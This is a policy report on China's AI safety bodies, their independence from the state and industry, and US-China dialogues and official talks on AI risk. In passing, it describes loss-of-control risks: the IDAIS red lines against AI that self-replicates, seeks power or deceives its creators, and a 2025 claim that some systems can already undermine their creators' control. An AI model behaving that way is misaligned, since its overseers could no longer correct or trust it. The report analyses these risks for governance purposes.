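No published Chinese rule requires developers to test frontier models for weapons assistance or loss of control before release. The CAC's compulsory assessment still centres on content. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said that China urgently needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards, but he did not list dangerous capabilities.

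In the same report, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies outlined a possible structure in which companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results, and regulators would recheck some of them. The Shanghai laboratory and CAICT could serve as the third parties, which would give their work influence it now lacks. But Li did not say that companies would have to wait for the results before launching a model.

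The CAC could probably introduce such a requirement without a new AI law, by adding frontier risks to the assessment that developers already have to pass. WG9 would be the natural body to write the test. If its experts proposed a threshold and the CAC enforced it over companies' objections, that would be far stronger evidence of expert influence than any shared phrase.

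## How independent are these institutions?

China's AI safety bodies depend on the state for money, permission or both. Most belong to a ministry, a city or a university, and the one private organisation, Concordia AI, needs officials' goodwill to keep working. Even so, their leaders have warned publicly that AI could wipe out humanity, some of the bodies name Chinese models that do badly in tests, and nobody is known to have lost a post for it. But they don't appear to criticise the state's own use of AI for censorship and surveillance.

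### Who appoints and who pays?

"Unclear" in this table means that published accounts do not settle the point.

| Body | Who appoints its leaders | Who pays | Party committee over management | What it publishes | Does it build or promote AI? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BAAI | Unclear | Beijing city and the science ministry | Unclear | Research and model rankings | Builds models and helps start-ups |
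| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Unclear | Shanghai city, perhaps also the central government | Unclear | Risk results that name models | Builds models |
| Beijing-AISI | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Test results that name models | Not known for building large models |
| CAICT | Unclear, but it belongs to MIIT | The state; any testing fees are unclear | Unclear, but likely | Results, mostly without model names | Promotes the AI industry |
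| Tsinghua centres | Unclear, but the Party has a large say in university staffing | A state university; other donors unclear | Yes, at university level | Papers, policy advice and commentary | Yao's institute trains start-up founders |
| Concordia AI | Its founder runs it; owners unclear | DeepSeek for one assessment; others unclear | None known | Results that name model families | Advises developers |
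| CnAISDA | No director announced | No known budget | Unclear | Proposals and event summaries | Several members build models |

The gaps in information about Party committees matter because, as Sheehan notes, real political power lies with the Party. More is known about universities. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) cites research that found extensive Party control over university administration, staffing and research priorities. A Tsinghua professor can be outspoken, but the people who decide on jobs and budgets answer to the Party. Even Concordia AI could have a Party branch, since the Party's constitution calls for one in any organisation, including private companies, with at least three Party members.

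The cities that pay for the two big laboratories want AI to grow. Shanghai's acting mayor unveiled the Shanghai AI Laboratory in 2020 at a ceremony where investors signed deals worth more than 30 billion yuan (He, *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC*, 2020). In May 2026 the city promised another 1 billion yuan ($146 million) a year for five years to help AI companies grow (City News Service, *Shanghai Boosts AI Corporate Development With Additional Funds*, 2026). Two months later, according to Fudan University, Shanghai's Party committee directed the city to be at the forefront of both AI development and governance. The laboratory's safety work fits that plan well, but a director who called for a halt to development would be opposing it.

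BAAI has similar political ties. Beijing's mayor, who is also the city's deputy Party secretary, spoke at the opening of its 2025 conference, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *BAAI Conference 2025 Opens, Yin Yong Attends and Delivers Remarks* (2025).

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) also has commercial ties. It describes itself as a non-profit and counts leading AI companies among its founding members. Several researchers who worked on its WuDao model now lead start-ups (Jiang, *Beijing non-profit academy offers open-source AI tools to fuel country's adoption*, 2024). Huang Tiejun, a Peking University professor who has led BAAI, called incubating companies a "by-product" of its work in an interview summarised by the university's Brain-inspired Lab (*Huang Tiejun*, 2025). BAAI's chairman in 2023, Zhang Hongjiang, was also a partner in a venture capital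 firm, an adviser to the Carlyle Group and a director of three listed companies (Singapore Conference on AI, *Hongjiang Zhang*, 2023). When BAAI compares models on its FlagEval platform, it may therefore be judging the work of founding members or former colleagues, though there is no evidence that it has favoured them.

CAICT's first round of safety tests, in early 2024, raised the same problem. Elmgren and Guest list the eight models tested, including one from BAAI and one from the Shanghai laboratory. BAAI had also worked with CAICT on the wider testing platform. CAICT published the scores without saying which model received which score, so outsiders can't tell whether the state-backed laboratories' models were safer than Alibaba's.

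Less is known about Beijing-AISI than about the other institutions. The Asia Society names the Chinese Academy of Sciences as its sponsor, while Singer and colleagues compare it to a safety institute for the Beijing city government. A page from Beijing Normal University, apparently about the same institute, describes its role as connecting research with companies' self-regulation and with "government guidance and oversight". The institute may well answer to more than one body.

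### Seats on the regulator's committees

In October 2023 the China Cyberspace Security Association set up a committee on AI security with 58 founding members. Its chair was a deputy director of CNCERT, the cybersecurity emergency team. The vice-chairs were Huang of BAAI and Qiao Yu, the assistant director of the Shanghai laboratory, according to Gao in *China Cyberspace Security Association establishes a special AI regulation committee*. Alibaba and Huawei were among the companies that initiated the committee, but the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) manages the association. The committee later released the first collection of Chinese text for AI training that the state officially promoted.

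The Shanghai laboratory also leads the association's working group on safety evaluation, through which it has helped draft a guide to testing models that handle images as well as text. Shanghai's internet regulator proposed the guide. The other drafters were a city security-testing centre, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a subsidiary of SenseTime, a computer vision company that the United States has sanctioned for its role in surveillance in Xinjiang. SenseTime's founder, Tang Xiao'ou, directed the laboratory until he died in late 2023. Elmgren and Guest found some overlap in staff between SenseTime and the laboratory, though they did not measure how much.

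These posts give the laboratories a chance to influence the regulator's tests. They also make it awkward to say publicly that those tests are inadequate, or that a partner's products are harmful.

CAICT is even closer to the government. Its experts often publish articles that set out the industry ministry's position. In its 2023 report on large models, CAICT called for countries to develop tests together, but on the basis of respect for each other's "political security".

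### What happens to critics?

Several experts have spoken bluntly about AI and then done well. In 2023, Zeng Yi signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI and gave the UN Security Council a similar warning. Zeng sits on a national AI governance committee and went on to lead Beijing-AISI. In July 2024, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin publicly called for China to set up a safety institute, according to ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*. CnAISDA appeared seven months later.

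Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai laboratory, came closest to criticising the pace of development when he told the 2024 World AI Conference that safety technology was lagging behind AI's capabilities. According to MERICS's *Profile* of the laboratory, he wanted investment to shift towards safety. Less than two years later, he became chair of the safety working group at the standards committee TC260.

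But such warnings may not count as dissent in China. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* lists Huang and Zhou, the heads of two state-backed laboratories, among the scientists most vocal about safety. Xi Jinping has also spoken of unprecedented risks. And Zhou was asking for more money for work his own laboratory does, which is easier than asking anyone to stop.

Experts can also disagree with policy to some extent. The legal scholars who want a comprehensive AI law kept writing drafts despite opposition in state media. One of them, Zhang Linghan, pointed out that China relies on researchers' ethics, but she did not blame any official for it.

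Companies seem to be the safest targets for criticism. Concordia AI singled out Tencent's Hunyuan models for their biological risk, then expanded its monitoring platform the following year and won DeepSeek as a client. The Shanghai laboratory named the Chinese models it tested in its first assessment and again in its second. None of these bodies appears to have published a finding that embarrassed a ministry, so outsiders can't tell what would happen if one did.

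The consequences for Concordia AI could be severe. The authorities can close a private organisation, but they could also do it serious harm without closing it. Much of Concordia AI's work depends on state-backed partners such as the Shanghai laboratory and CAICT, with which it asked companies in 2024 for examples of good practice on frontier risks. If officials advised those partners to keep away, Concordia AI would lose many of its contacts, though it could still publish a newsletter.

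### What do they leave out?

*The party's AI* (2025), by the Australian think tank ASPI, says the Party is using large language models to automate censorship, strengthen surveillance and suppress dissent before it spreads. The seven risks in the Shanghai laboratory's assessments don't include these uses. Beijing-AISI tests models for privacy problems, which is different from examining how the police use AI.

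BAAI's testing platform, FlagEval, counted criticism of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) as a safety failure. When Elmgren and Guest examined it in 2024, its "safety and values" tests checked whether a model "maliciously slanders the CCP" or harms the national image, as well as whether it helps with crime and cyber attacks.

Experts from Tsinghua's security centre have discussed AI-enabled weapons and the control of nuclear weapons with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Those talks were about principles for both countries, and discussing such principles is much less risky than questioning what the Chinese army is building.

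Some scientists who worry about loss of control also work close to the military. Gao Wen has written in a Party newspaper about how to keep humans in control of AI. He directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, which has a formal partnership with the army's National University of Defense Technology and probably does some work on offensive hacking. The experts who guide the ethics group of CAICT's industry alliance come almost entirely from universities with especially close ties to the army.

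It is hard to know why these experts are silent. Some may approve of the state's use of AI, others may object privately, and many may simply consider it outside their field. Western academics have often been silent too. Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China's State-Backed AI Labs* (2025) reports on a review of about 30 major AI ethics centres, only two of which had publicly condemned Chinese abuses of AI since 2020. Centres at Oxford and Cambridge were among those that had not, though their universities worked with Chinese institutions. The foundation campaigns on the subject and paid for the research, but its count shows that academics can stay silent without a Party committee overseeing them. Speaking out is still far riskier in Beijing, where a researcher could lose a career or worse, than in Oxford, where the loss might be a research partnership.

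### Is "safety" a means of control?

The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and information control, argues that Western researchers have been too quick to see Chinese experts as partners in a common cause. In its view, the Party wants AI to strengthen the nation and keeps its own political goals central, which seriously limits what companies and scientists can do. It also argues that some of what the state calls safety is unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

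Its best evidence is the sample questions that accompany the national standard for chatbots. They treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as a possible form of terrorism and extremism. The project's researchers then asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's efforts instead. Alibaba's Qwen suggested some, alongside government-sponsored ones.

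The people overlap as well. Two scientists who contributed to the standard had also written a paper on international AI safety with Sheehan and Singer. The two scientists may have had nothing to do with the political questions. Still, foreigners can't assume that the scientists they meet at safety conferences are separate from the system that censors chatbots.

Such control can also spread abroad. China Media Project's *Guided Intelligence* reports that people in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates have adapted Chinese models in ways that censor human rights content or promote a narrower idea of rights. The Strategist's *'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* argues more broadly that the usual definition of AI safety leaves out protection from governments. If a government's power to shape what people believe is itself a severe risk, a laboratory that helps build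 that power makes the world less safe, even if its tests for bioweapons are good.

This is a strong argument about the state's system, but it doesn't explain all of the institutions' work. Stopping a model from discussing Taiwan doesn't require knowing whether it can copy itself to another server. A body concerned only with control would also have little reason to publish the Shanghai laboratory's warning about biological misuse or CAICT's results on attack code, which reflect badly on companies that China is proud of.

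When these institutions report that a model is dangerous, they show independence from companies more than from the state. Most of the models belong to private firms, and such a report gives officials another reason to supervise the firm. The Party has no obvious reason to suppress the report unless it hurts exports or embarrasses the regulator that approved the model.

Foreigners can therefore use much of the technical work without accepting the state's idea of safety. A test of whether an agent can break into a server gives the same result no matter who funds it, as long as others can repeat it. A general score for "safety and values" is harder to use this way because it may combine results on hacking with results on loyalty to the Party.

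### Britain and the United States by the same test

The British and American safety institutes aren't independent of their governments either. Both are part of government departments that also promote the technology industry. The American institute belongs to the Department of Commerce.

Politics has visibly affected the US AI Safety Institute. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI within hours of taking office in January 2025, and the institute's founding director resigned soon afterwards. That June the Commerce Department removed "safety" from the institute's name, although Singer and colleagues note that the institute kept many of its core functions. Britain had already replaced "safety" with "security" in its own institute's name. The British institute also depends on developers to let it test models before release, which gives it a reason not to offend them.

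The difference is that outsiders can see most of this. Legislators can question the institutes' leaders, and a researcher who quits can criticize the government in a newspaper. The British institute's budget is public, but nobody outside CnAISDA seems to know whether CnAISDA has a budget.

Private groups in the West also take different approaches to company money. FAR.AI, an American research non-profit, charges developers of frontier models for its work to avoid subsidising private firms. In *We are committed to transparency*, it publishes its financial statements and says it has strict safeguards for its independence. The Collective Intelligence Project, another American non-profit, currently accepts only charitable donations. That avoids pressure from developers, but a group that relies on a few donors may be reluctant to upset them.

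Concordia AI's arrangement with DeepSeek resembles FAR.AI's approach. But readers don't have a full account of Concordia AI's income, so they can't tell whether DeepSeek's fee was a small part of the budget or most of it.

### Does independence cost influence?

Officials listened to China's nuclear scientists because the scientists were insiders whose knowledge they needed. The scientists were still willing to push back, as their requests for more tests showed. But they argued inside the state, and foreign readers could not have learned about their requests from their publications.

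The AI experts face a similar choice between influencing officials and criticizing them publicly. Zhou can tell the CAC in a meeting that its compulsory tests miss the most dangerous capabilities, and officials may listen because he chairs the group that writes the standards. If he published the same criticism, he might lose that position. Concordia AI can publish more freely, but officials can ignore what it writes. It has tried to gain some influence while keeping some freedom to publish by joining TC260's working group, but each official role gives it more to lose from a harsh report.

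Singer and colleagues describe the people behind CnAISDA as a minority in a policy world focused on development and competition. These experts have good reason to work within the system, since they have no elections to contest and little press to appeal to. Foreigners who want them to denounce censorship may be asking them to give up whatever chance they have of getting dangerous models tested.

That argument is weaker if the insiders never say anything unwelcome, because they may then be useful to the state mainly for appearances. Outsiders can't observe the private meetings where these experts might be speaking up, but they can check whether the rules change afterwards. The tests for severe risks that many of these experts want are still not compulsory.

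Independence from the companies is easier to combine with influence. A regulator checking whether a model is dangerous needs a tester with no stake in the result. The nuclear scientists had a stake because their work depended on nuclear tests. BAAI and the Shanghai laboratory have one because they build models, and CAICT has one because it organises the industry. China could assign testing to a state institute that builds no models and takes no money from developers. Such an institute would be no freer to criticise the Party, but it would be more credible when it judged a Chinese company's model safe.

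## What have unofficial dialogues and joint research produced?

Foreigners mostly meet China's AI safety experts at unofficial dialogues and through joint scientific projects. Since 2019 these have produced calls to ban the most dangerous kinds of AI, reports on terminology and a shared list of research priorities. Chinese and Western experts have agreed on much in writing but have rarely run tests together. The clearest joint test, an exercise with Singapore in 2024, was about cultural stereotypes rather than weapons or loss of control.

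### The main dialogues

| Dialogue | Meetings | Main participants | Texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) | Four, from October 2023 to July 2025 | AI scientists, with some governance experts and company executives | A joint statement from each meeting |
| Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) | 14 rounds from October 2019 to mid-2026 | Foreign policy and security experts | Reports and essays, mostly by each side separately |
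| National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and the China-U.S. Green Fund | Eight rounds by October 2025, the last two a year apart | Former officials, business people and academics | A consensus agreement with advice to both governments |

Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell convened the first IDAIS meeting, near Oxford. The Safe AI Forum, which supports the series, takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. It planned a fifth meeting for early 2026, but there is no public sign that it took place.

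A few Chinese experts attend several of these forums. Xiao Qian of CISS takes part in the talks with Brookings and joined the National Committee's dialogue. Yao, Zhang and Xue Lan have signed IDAIS statements and help steer a separate scientific project in Singapore. When different forums reach similar conclusions, it may be because the same people took part.

### Red lines

The most ambitious IDAIS statement came from a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. The signatories wanted to prohibit the development of AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyber attacks. The next day they presented these "red lines" to senior Chinese officials, who expressed enthusiasm, according to the organisers' account, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

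Six months later, in Venice, the scientists proposed that developers should have to show their own country's authorities that a system will not cross the red lines. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces their suggestion that countries could open their markets only to companies that meet global standards. In Shanghai in July 2025, the signatories said that some AI systems already had the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control. They called for an international body to coordinate standards and verify that nobody crosses the red lines.

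These statements don't bind the signatories' employers. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed in Beijing. In August 2026 the company, now called Z.AI, released the weights of GLM-5.3 despite the model's hacking ability. One could argue that this crossed the line on cyber attacks or that the line was meant for something worse, and there is no agreed test to settle the question.

CAICT's AI director, Wei Kai, and his colleague Hu Naying signed the Shanghai statement, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Four months later, CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, but the following February it added the subject to its safety benchmark. The dialogue may have contributed to that change, but rapid progress in AI agents could also explain it.

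Wei now helps lead TC260's AI safety working group under Zhou Bowen, who also attended the Shanghai meeting and whose laboratory helped host it. The working group is probably the best route from IDAIS into Chinese policy, because people who heard the scientists' arguments now help write the standards, though no Chinese rule yet enforces the red lines.

### What Americans and Chinese agreed in October 2025

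The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) is more specific about what the two governments should do. Its main recommendations on AI risk are:

- Neither country should launch cyber attacks on the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure.
- Official talks on AI safety should focus on "interoperable" evaluations, so that each country can keep its own tests but make use of the other's results.
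- Leading laboratories and safety experts should hold a high-level dialogue on loss of control, protected from other disputes between the two countries.
- The two countries should promote red lines at the United Nations and invite countries such as Britain, Canada and Singapore to discuss extreme risks.

The delegates did not promise to do any of this themselves. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former US director of national intelligence, led the American side, and Xu Lin, chairman of the Green Fund, led the Chinese side. Many delegates knew more about chips, telecommunications or trade than about frontier AI, though the group included two Tsinghua governance specialists, Xiao Qian and Liang Zheng.

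The recommendation on evaluations is the most practical of the four. The delegates recognised that *anquan* doesn't exactly match what Americans mean by "AI security", so a single standard would force them to decide whether the standard should cover political content. Two institutes could compare their hacking tests without making that decision.

The delegates also wanted unofficial talks to be formally linked to official ones in 2026. The governments resumed talks on AI that year, but no public evidence shows that they were following this advice.

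### Misuse by criminals and terrorists

The talks between Brookings and CISS have lasted the longest. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) says that each side has released three reports on AI terminology. This work is useful because the two countries use words such as "security" so differently.

The dialogue may also have helped to bring about official talks. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says it helped lay the groundwork for the Geneva meeting of May 2024, but doesn't explain how. Commissioned research is one plausible route. CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the centre carries out projects for Chinese ministries, including the foreign ministry, which led the Chinese team in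 Geneva.

In January 2026, Brookings published essays by members of both delegations on "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists, who might misuse AI. Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, made three proposals for the United States and China:

1. Agree on safety guidelines for what models may help with, so that an attacker refused by American models can't simply switch to a Chinese one.
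2. Share information about people who try to misuse models, including examples of their prompts and the models' answers.
3. Set up a hotline for crises, for example in case a private group disguises its attack as the work of the other government.

Qi Haotian, from the Chinese delegation, supported the proposals but wanted to start with small steps, such as parallel safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. He also opposed broad limits on the spread of AI capabilities because he thought such limits could hold back poorer countries. His colleague Zheng Lefeng argued that the two countries could not solve the problem alone. Governments kept nuclear weapons from terrorists partly by controlling rare materials, whereas AI models are cheap and widely available. He therefore wanted to take any bilateral understanding to the United Nations, including its new scientific panel on AI.

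Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings was more doubtful about enforcement. Biology laboratories and computers lack the large, distinctive sites that inspectors look for in nuclear arms control, and countries have never agreed on how to verify the ban on biological weapons. He still saw promise in screening the customers of companies that make synthetic DNA.

The proposals represent only their authors' views, and the two delegations did not adopt them as a joint text. CISS discussed the subject with Brookings again in Munich in February and published its own report, *Misuse of Advanced AI by Non-State Actors* (2026), in March.

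Chan's guidelines would suit closed models best, because users can strip the safeguards from open ones. Chinese companies release many of the strongest open models, so guidelines that excluded open models would miss much of the problem. Restricting open models, however, might be hard to reconcile with Qi's position.

### Shared texts and shared tests

Chinese scientists also contribute to the two main international documents on AI safety research. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, reviews existing evidence. The 2026 edition has two senior advisers from Tsinghua, and its contributors also include Zeng Yi of Beijing-AISI, who sat on an earlier UN advisory body on AI. Contributing doesn't require a laboratory to share unpublished results or run joint experiments.

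The Singapore Consensus sets priorities for future research. It grew out of a conference in April 2025. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore Conference on AI, 2025), researchers there tried to identify technical problems that most of them considered important. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) followed a second conference in May 2026 and brought together contributions from more than 100 people in 13 countries.

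Five of the 14 members of the steering committee work at or lead Chinese institutions: Yao, Zhang, Xue, Zhou and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. Staff from CAICT, the Shanghai laboratory, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei contributed alongside people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British safety institute. They all took part as individuals.

The contributors agreed on fairly precise research tasks. They wanted studies of how much a model adds to a would-be attacker's abilities, and tests that still work when a model recognises them. They also wanted developers to find out how dangerous others could make an open model, by retraining it for harmful purposes before release.

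Four months later, Z.AI and Concordia AI included this last idea in their framework for open-weight models. The framework shows one way an international research priority can reach a Chinese developer, but it isn't evidence that the consensus persuaded a new group of people, because Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI was a lead writer of both documents.

The 2026 consensus came with a second report, on managing the risks of AI agents, for which leading developers described their own practices. These descriptions of safeguards go further than a general statement, but they are not test results.

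Researchers came closer to joint testing in Singapore's red-teaming exercise of November and December 2024. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singaporean government agency, organised it with the American non-profit Humane Intelligence. According to Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025), more than 350 participants from nine countries tested four language models for stereotypes. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* records that BAAI was the Chinese partner and that the Chinese part of the exercise used English and Chinese.

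IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* points out that no single organisation can test models across so many languages and cultures, which is a good reason to test them jointly. A Chinese participant may notice an insulting stereotype that an American misses. The findings were also safe to share, since a list of offensive answers about ethnic groups has little military use.

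Singapore's safety institute said that such exercises support the testing work of the international network of safety institutes, so BAAI indirectly helped a network that China had not joined. Three of the network's members, Singapore, Japan and Britain, have since led a joint exercise on testing models in different languages, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. No Chinese institute is publicly known to have run a joint test with a Western government on biological weapons, hacking or loss of control.

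### What the Entity List forbids

In 2024, *Chinese AISI Counterparts* named BAAI among the five most promising Chinese partners for Western safety institutes. In March 2025, the US Commerce Department put BAAI on the Entity List, which restricts exports to organisations that the government considers a threat to American security or foreign policy.

The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) that it listed BAAI for seeking American products to support China's military modernisation and for developing large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes. BAAI called the decision unjustified. Cheng (2025), in *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*, reported its reply that its research was publicly accessible and that it had taken part in international dialogues on AI safety. Accessible research and participation in safety dialogues do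 not rule out military work.

The listing doesn't make all contact with BAAI illegal. Anyone sending it an item covered by American export rules needs a licence, which the government will normally refuse. The rule also covers some products made outside the United States, so a partner in Singapore or Britain may need a licence too. But the Bureau of Industry and Security exempts fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists would ordinarily publish.

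| Activity with BAAI | Likely position for an American |
| --- | --- |
| Talking at a conference about published work | Allowed |
| Writing a paper based on fundamental research | Allowed |
| Running a public benchmark and publishing the method | Probably allowed, if no controlled item changes hands |
| Giving a visiting BAAI researcher controlled source code | May need a licence, even inside the United States |
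| Sending BAAI advanced chips for safety tests | Needs a licence, which the government will probably refuse |

The restrictions therefore affect joint testing much more than joint statements. A government institute may keep its most sensitive tests secret, and secret tests are harder to treat as fundamental research.

Export controls can discourage even permitted collaboration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, updated November 2025) tell companies that any dealing with a listed organisation is a "red flag" and recommend caution. Under *Export Control Considerations for Entities on BIS Entity List*, researchers at Berkeley Lab, an American national laboratory, have to consider whether a visitor would need access to controlled technology and whether the project really counts as fundamental research. A scientist with other possible partners might choose to work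 with them instead.

BAAI's links with universities complicate matters further. The rules on sharing technology can apply to someone who represents a listed body, so an American partner has to find out whether a professor with a BAAI post is representing BAAI.

The listing may already have affected the dialogues. BAAI leaders signed the first three IDAIS statements but not the fourth, issued in Shanghai four months after the listing. That could be a coincidence, since Zeng Yi, who works elsewhere, did the same.

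Visas are another obstacle. Both delegations to the National Committee's dialogue urged the United States to make it easier for Chinese AI and chip researchers to attend conferences and to avoid unjustified visa refusals. Senior figures can meet in Venice or Singapore, but the younger researchers who would do the joint work may not get invitations or travel money.

### Can safety research spread dangerous skills?

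Some safety research could help a rival build more dangerous AI. Z.AI improved GLM-5.3's hacking by letting it practise in controlled environments. A realistic environment for testing whether a model can break into a computer could also be used to train it to do so. If an American institute gave its best test environment to a Chinese laboratory, it might improve both the laboratory's tests and its models' hacking skills. A Chinese institute would take the same risk by sharing its environments with an American laboratory.

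Biology presents similar problems. To filter dangerous material out of a model's training data, researchers first have to decide which material is dangerous, and a detailed list could help someone looking for it. Methods that make models follow instructions more reliably can also make them more useful to an army or a police force.

Casper and Mindermann argue that countries can share much safety research, except sensitive intellectual property, while losing little or no competitive advantage. They also think some risks are too international for one country to handle. MacCarthy and Schonander give a more self-interested reason for Americans. They cite an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests about bioweapons less reliably than American models did. Americans would also benefit if its developer learned to make safer models, because a terrorist anywhere can download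 an open model.

People who favour exchange often suggest starting with terminology, incident reporting and test methods. Terminology is the easiest of these to share. The risk of sharing test methods depends on the material, since advice on how many times to repeat a test reveals almost nothing dangerous, while a working set of attacks may reveal a lot.

Incident reporting can be risky because of what a useful report would contain. Suppose a criminal group uses an American model to attack a Chinese power company and makes the attack look like the work of the US government, which is the kind of crisis that Chan wants a hotline for. An American official could say that a private group was responsible and that the developer had closed the group's accounts without teaching anyone how to attack a power company.

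But Chinese officials would have little reason to believe it without evidence. They would want to see the group's prompts, the code the model wrote and the developer's records. The prompts might show how to get round the model's safeguards, and the code might work against American power companies too. The records could reveal how the developer detects misuse.

A brief report is therefore the safest to send but the hardest to believe. The two countries could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on a short standard form that gives the time of the attack, the type of target and whether the attack is still going on. They could also agree on what further evidence to show if the other side doubted the report, and who could see it. Experts from Brookings and CISS could draft the form without exchanging attack code.

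## Do the experts take part in talks between governments?

As far as outsiders can tell, the experts don't take part in these talks. The American and Chinese governments have discussed AI risk at several official meetings since 2024, but no public account places anyone from CAICT, the Shanghai laboratory, the Tsinghua centres, Concordia AI or CnAISDA on the Chinese side. Diplomats led the Chinese team in 2024, and trade officials led it in 2026. Neither government seems to have published full lists of delegates, so an expert may have attended unannounced. Experts may also have briefed the officials beforehand.

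| Meeting | Chinese lead | American lead | Result on AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Foreign ministry | National Security Council and State Department | No joint statement |
| Lima, November 2024 | Xi Jinping | Joe Biden | Humans to control decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Xi | Donald Trump | Agreement to start an official dialogue |
| New York, September 2026 | Vice-Premier He Lifeng | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | First AI talks under the trade negotiations |
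| Washington, September 2026 | Xi | Trump | Further talks in November and a channel for AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Xi | Trump | Humans to take part in major military decisions, according to Bessent |

### Geneva

Biden and Xi agreed to hold official talks on AI after their meeting in San Francisco in 2023, and the two teams met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American team, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. China's science ministry, planning agency (NDRC), internet regulator (CAC) and industry ministry (MIIT) had supporting roles.

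The leader was an odd choice for a technical conversation, because a different foreign ministry department, arms control, coordinates the ministry's work on AI. MIIT could have brought someone from CAICT, which it oversees, but there is no sign that it did.

According to Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, the Americans brought technical experts to the talks to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Geopolitechs adds that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as the two countries had once used climate talks.

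The Americans also raised the misuse of AI, including by China, which probably meant surveillance and disinformation. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on AI chips and wanted the United Nations to lead on global rules, an approach the Americans did not endorse.

The talks produced no joint statement, project or set of rules. Geopolitechs found this unsurprising for a first meeting and thought the tone fairly positive, while Singer calls the talks a failure. The governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026, two years later, which supports Singer's view.

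### The promise on nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs describes this as the first time the two countries' leaders had confirmed that AI should not decide on nuclear strikes.

Concordia AI credits the Geneva talks with producing this agreement. The delegates may have helped prepare it, but the leaders could easily have agreed without the talks. Neither government is likely to have wanted a computer to decide on a nuclear launch, so they gave up little by making the promise.

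The promise also leaves a lot undefined. An officer with two minutes to approve a machine's recommendation is only formally in control. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's security centre thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He wants the two countries to work out detailed ways to assess and control the risks, and to bring in Britain, France and Russia. His centre had been discussing AI and security with the Brookings Institution since 2019, so unofficial talks may have contributed to the Lima statement, though nobody has shown how.

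### How the talks restarted

When Trump returned to office, his administration showed little interest in a safety dialogue and focused on chips. But by May 2026, American models had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Bessent was warning that attackers could use AI against American banks.

After Trump visited Beijing that month, China's foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. Trump was less definite, telling Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to agree on them while the two countries were competing. Bessent had the narrower aim of keeping powerful models away from criminals and terrorists.

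Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin. On 20 September he met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The talks left out chip export controls, which had caused a lot of friction in Geneva.

The meeting was part of the eighth round of the two countries' trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry named He Lifeng and Bessent as the leads on AI, according to National Business Daily's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026), but did not name any technical advisers. The ministry also said that follow-up work would stay within the trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

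Xi arrived in Washington three days later. During his visit, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The next round of the dialogue is set for November. The governments also agreed to speed up work on communication in military crises (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

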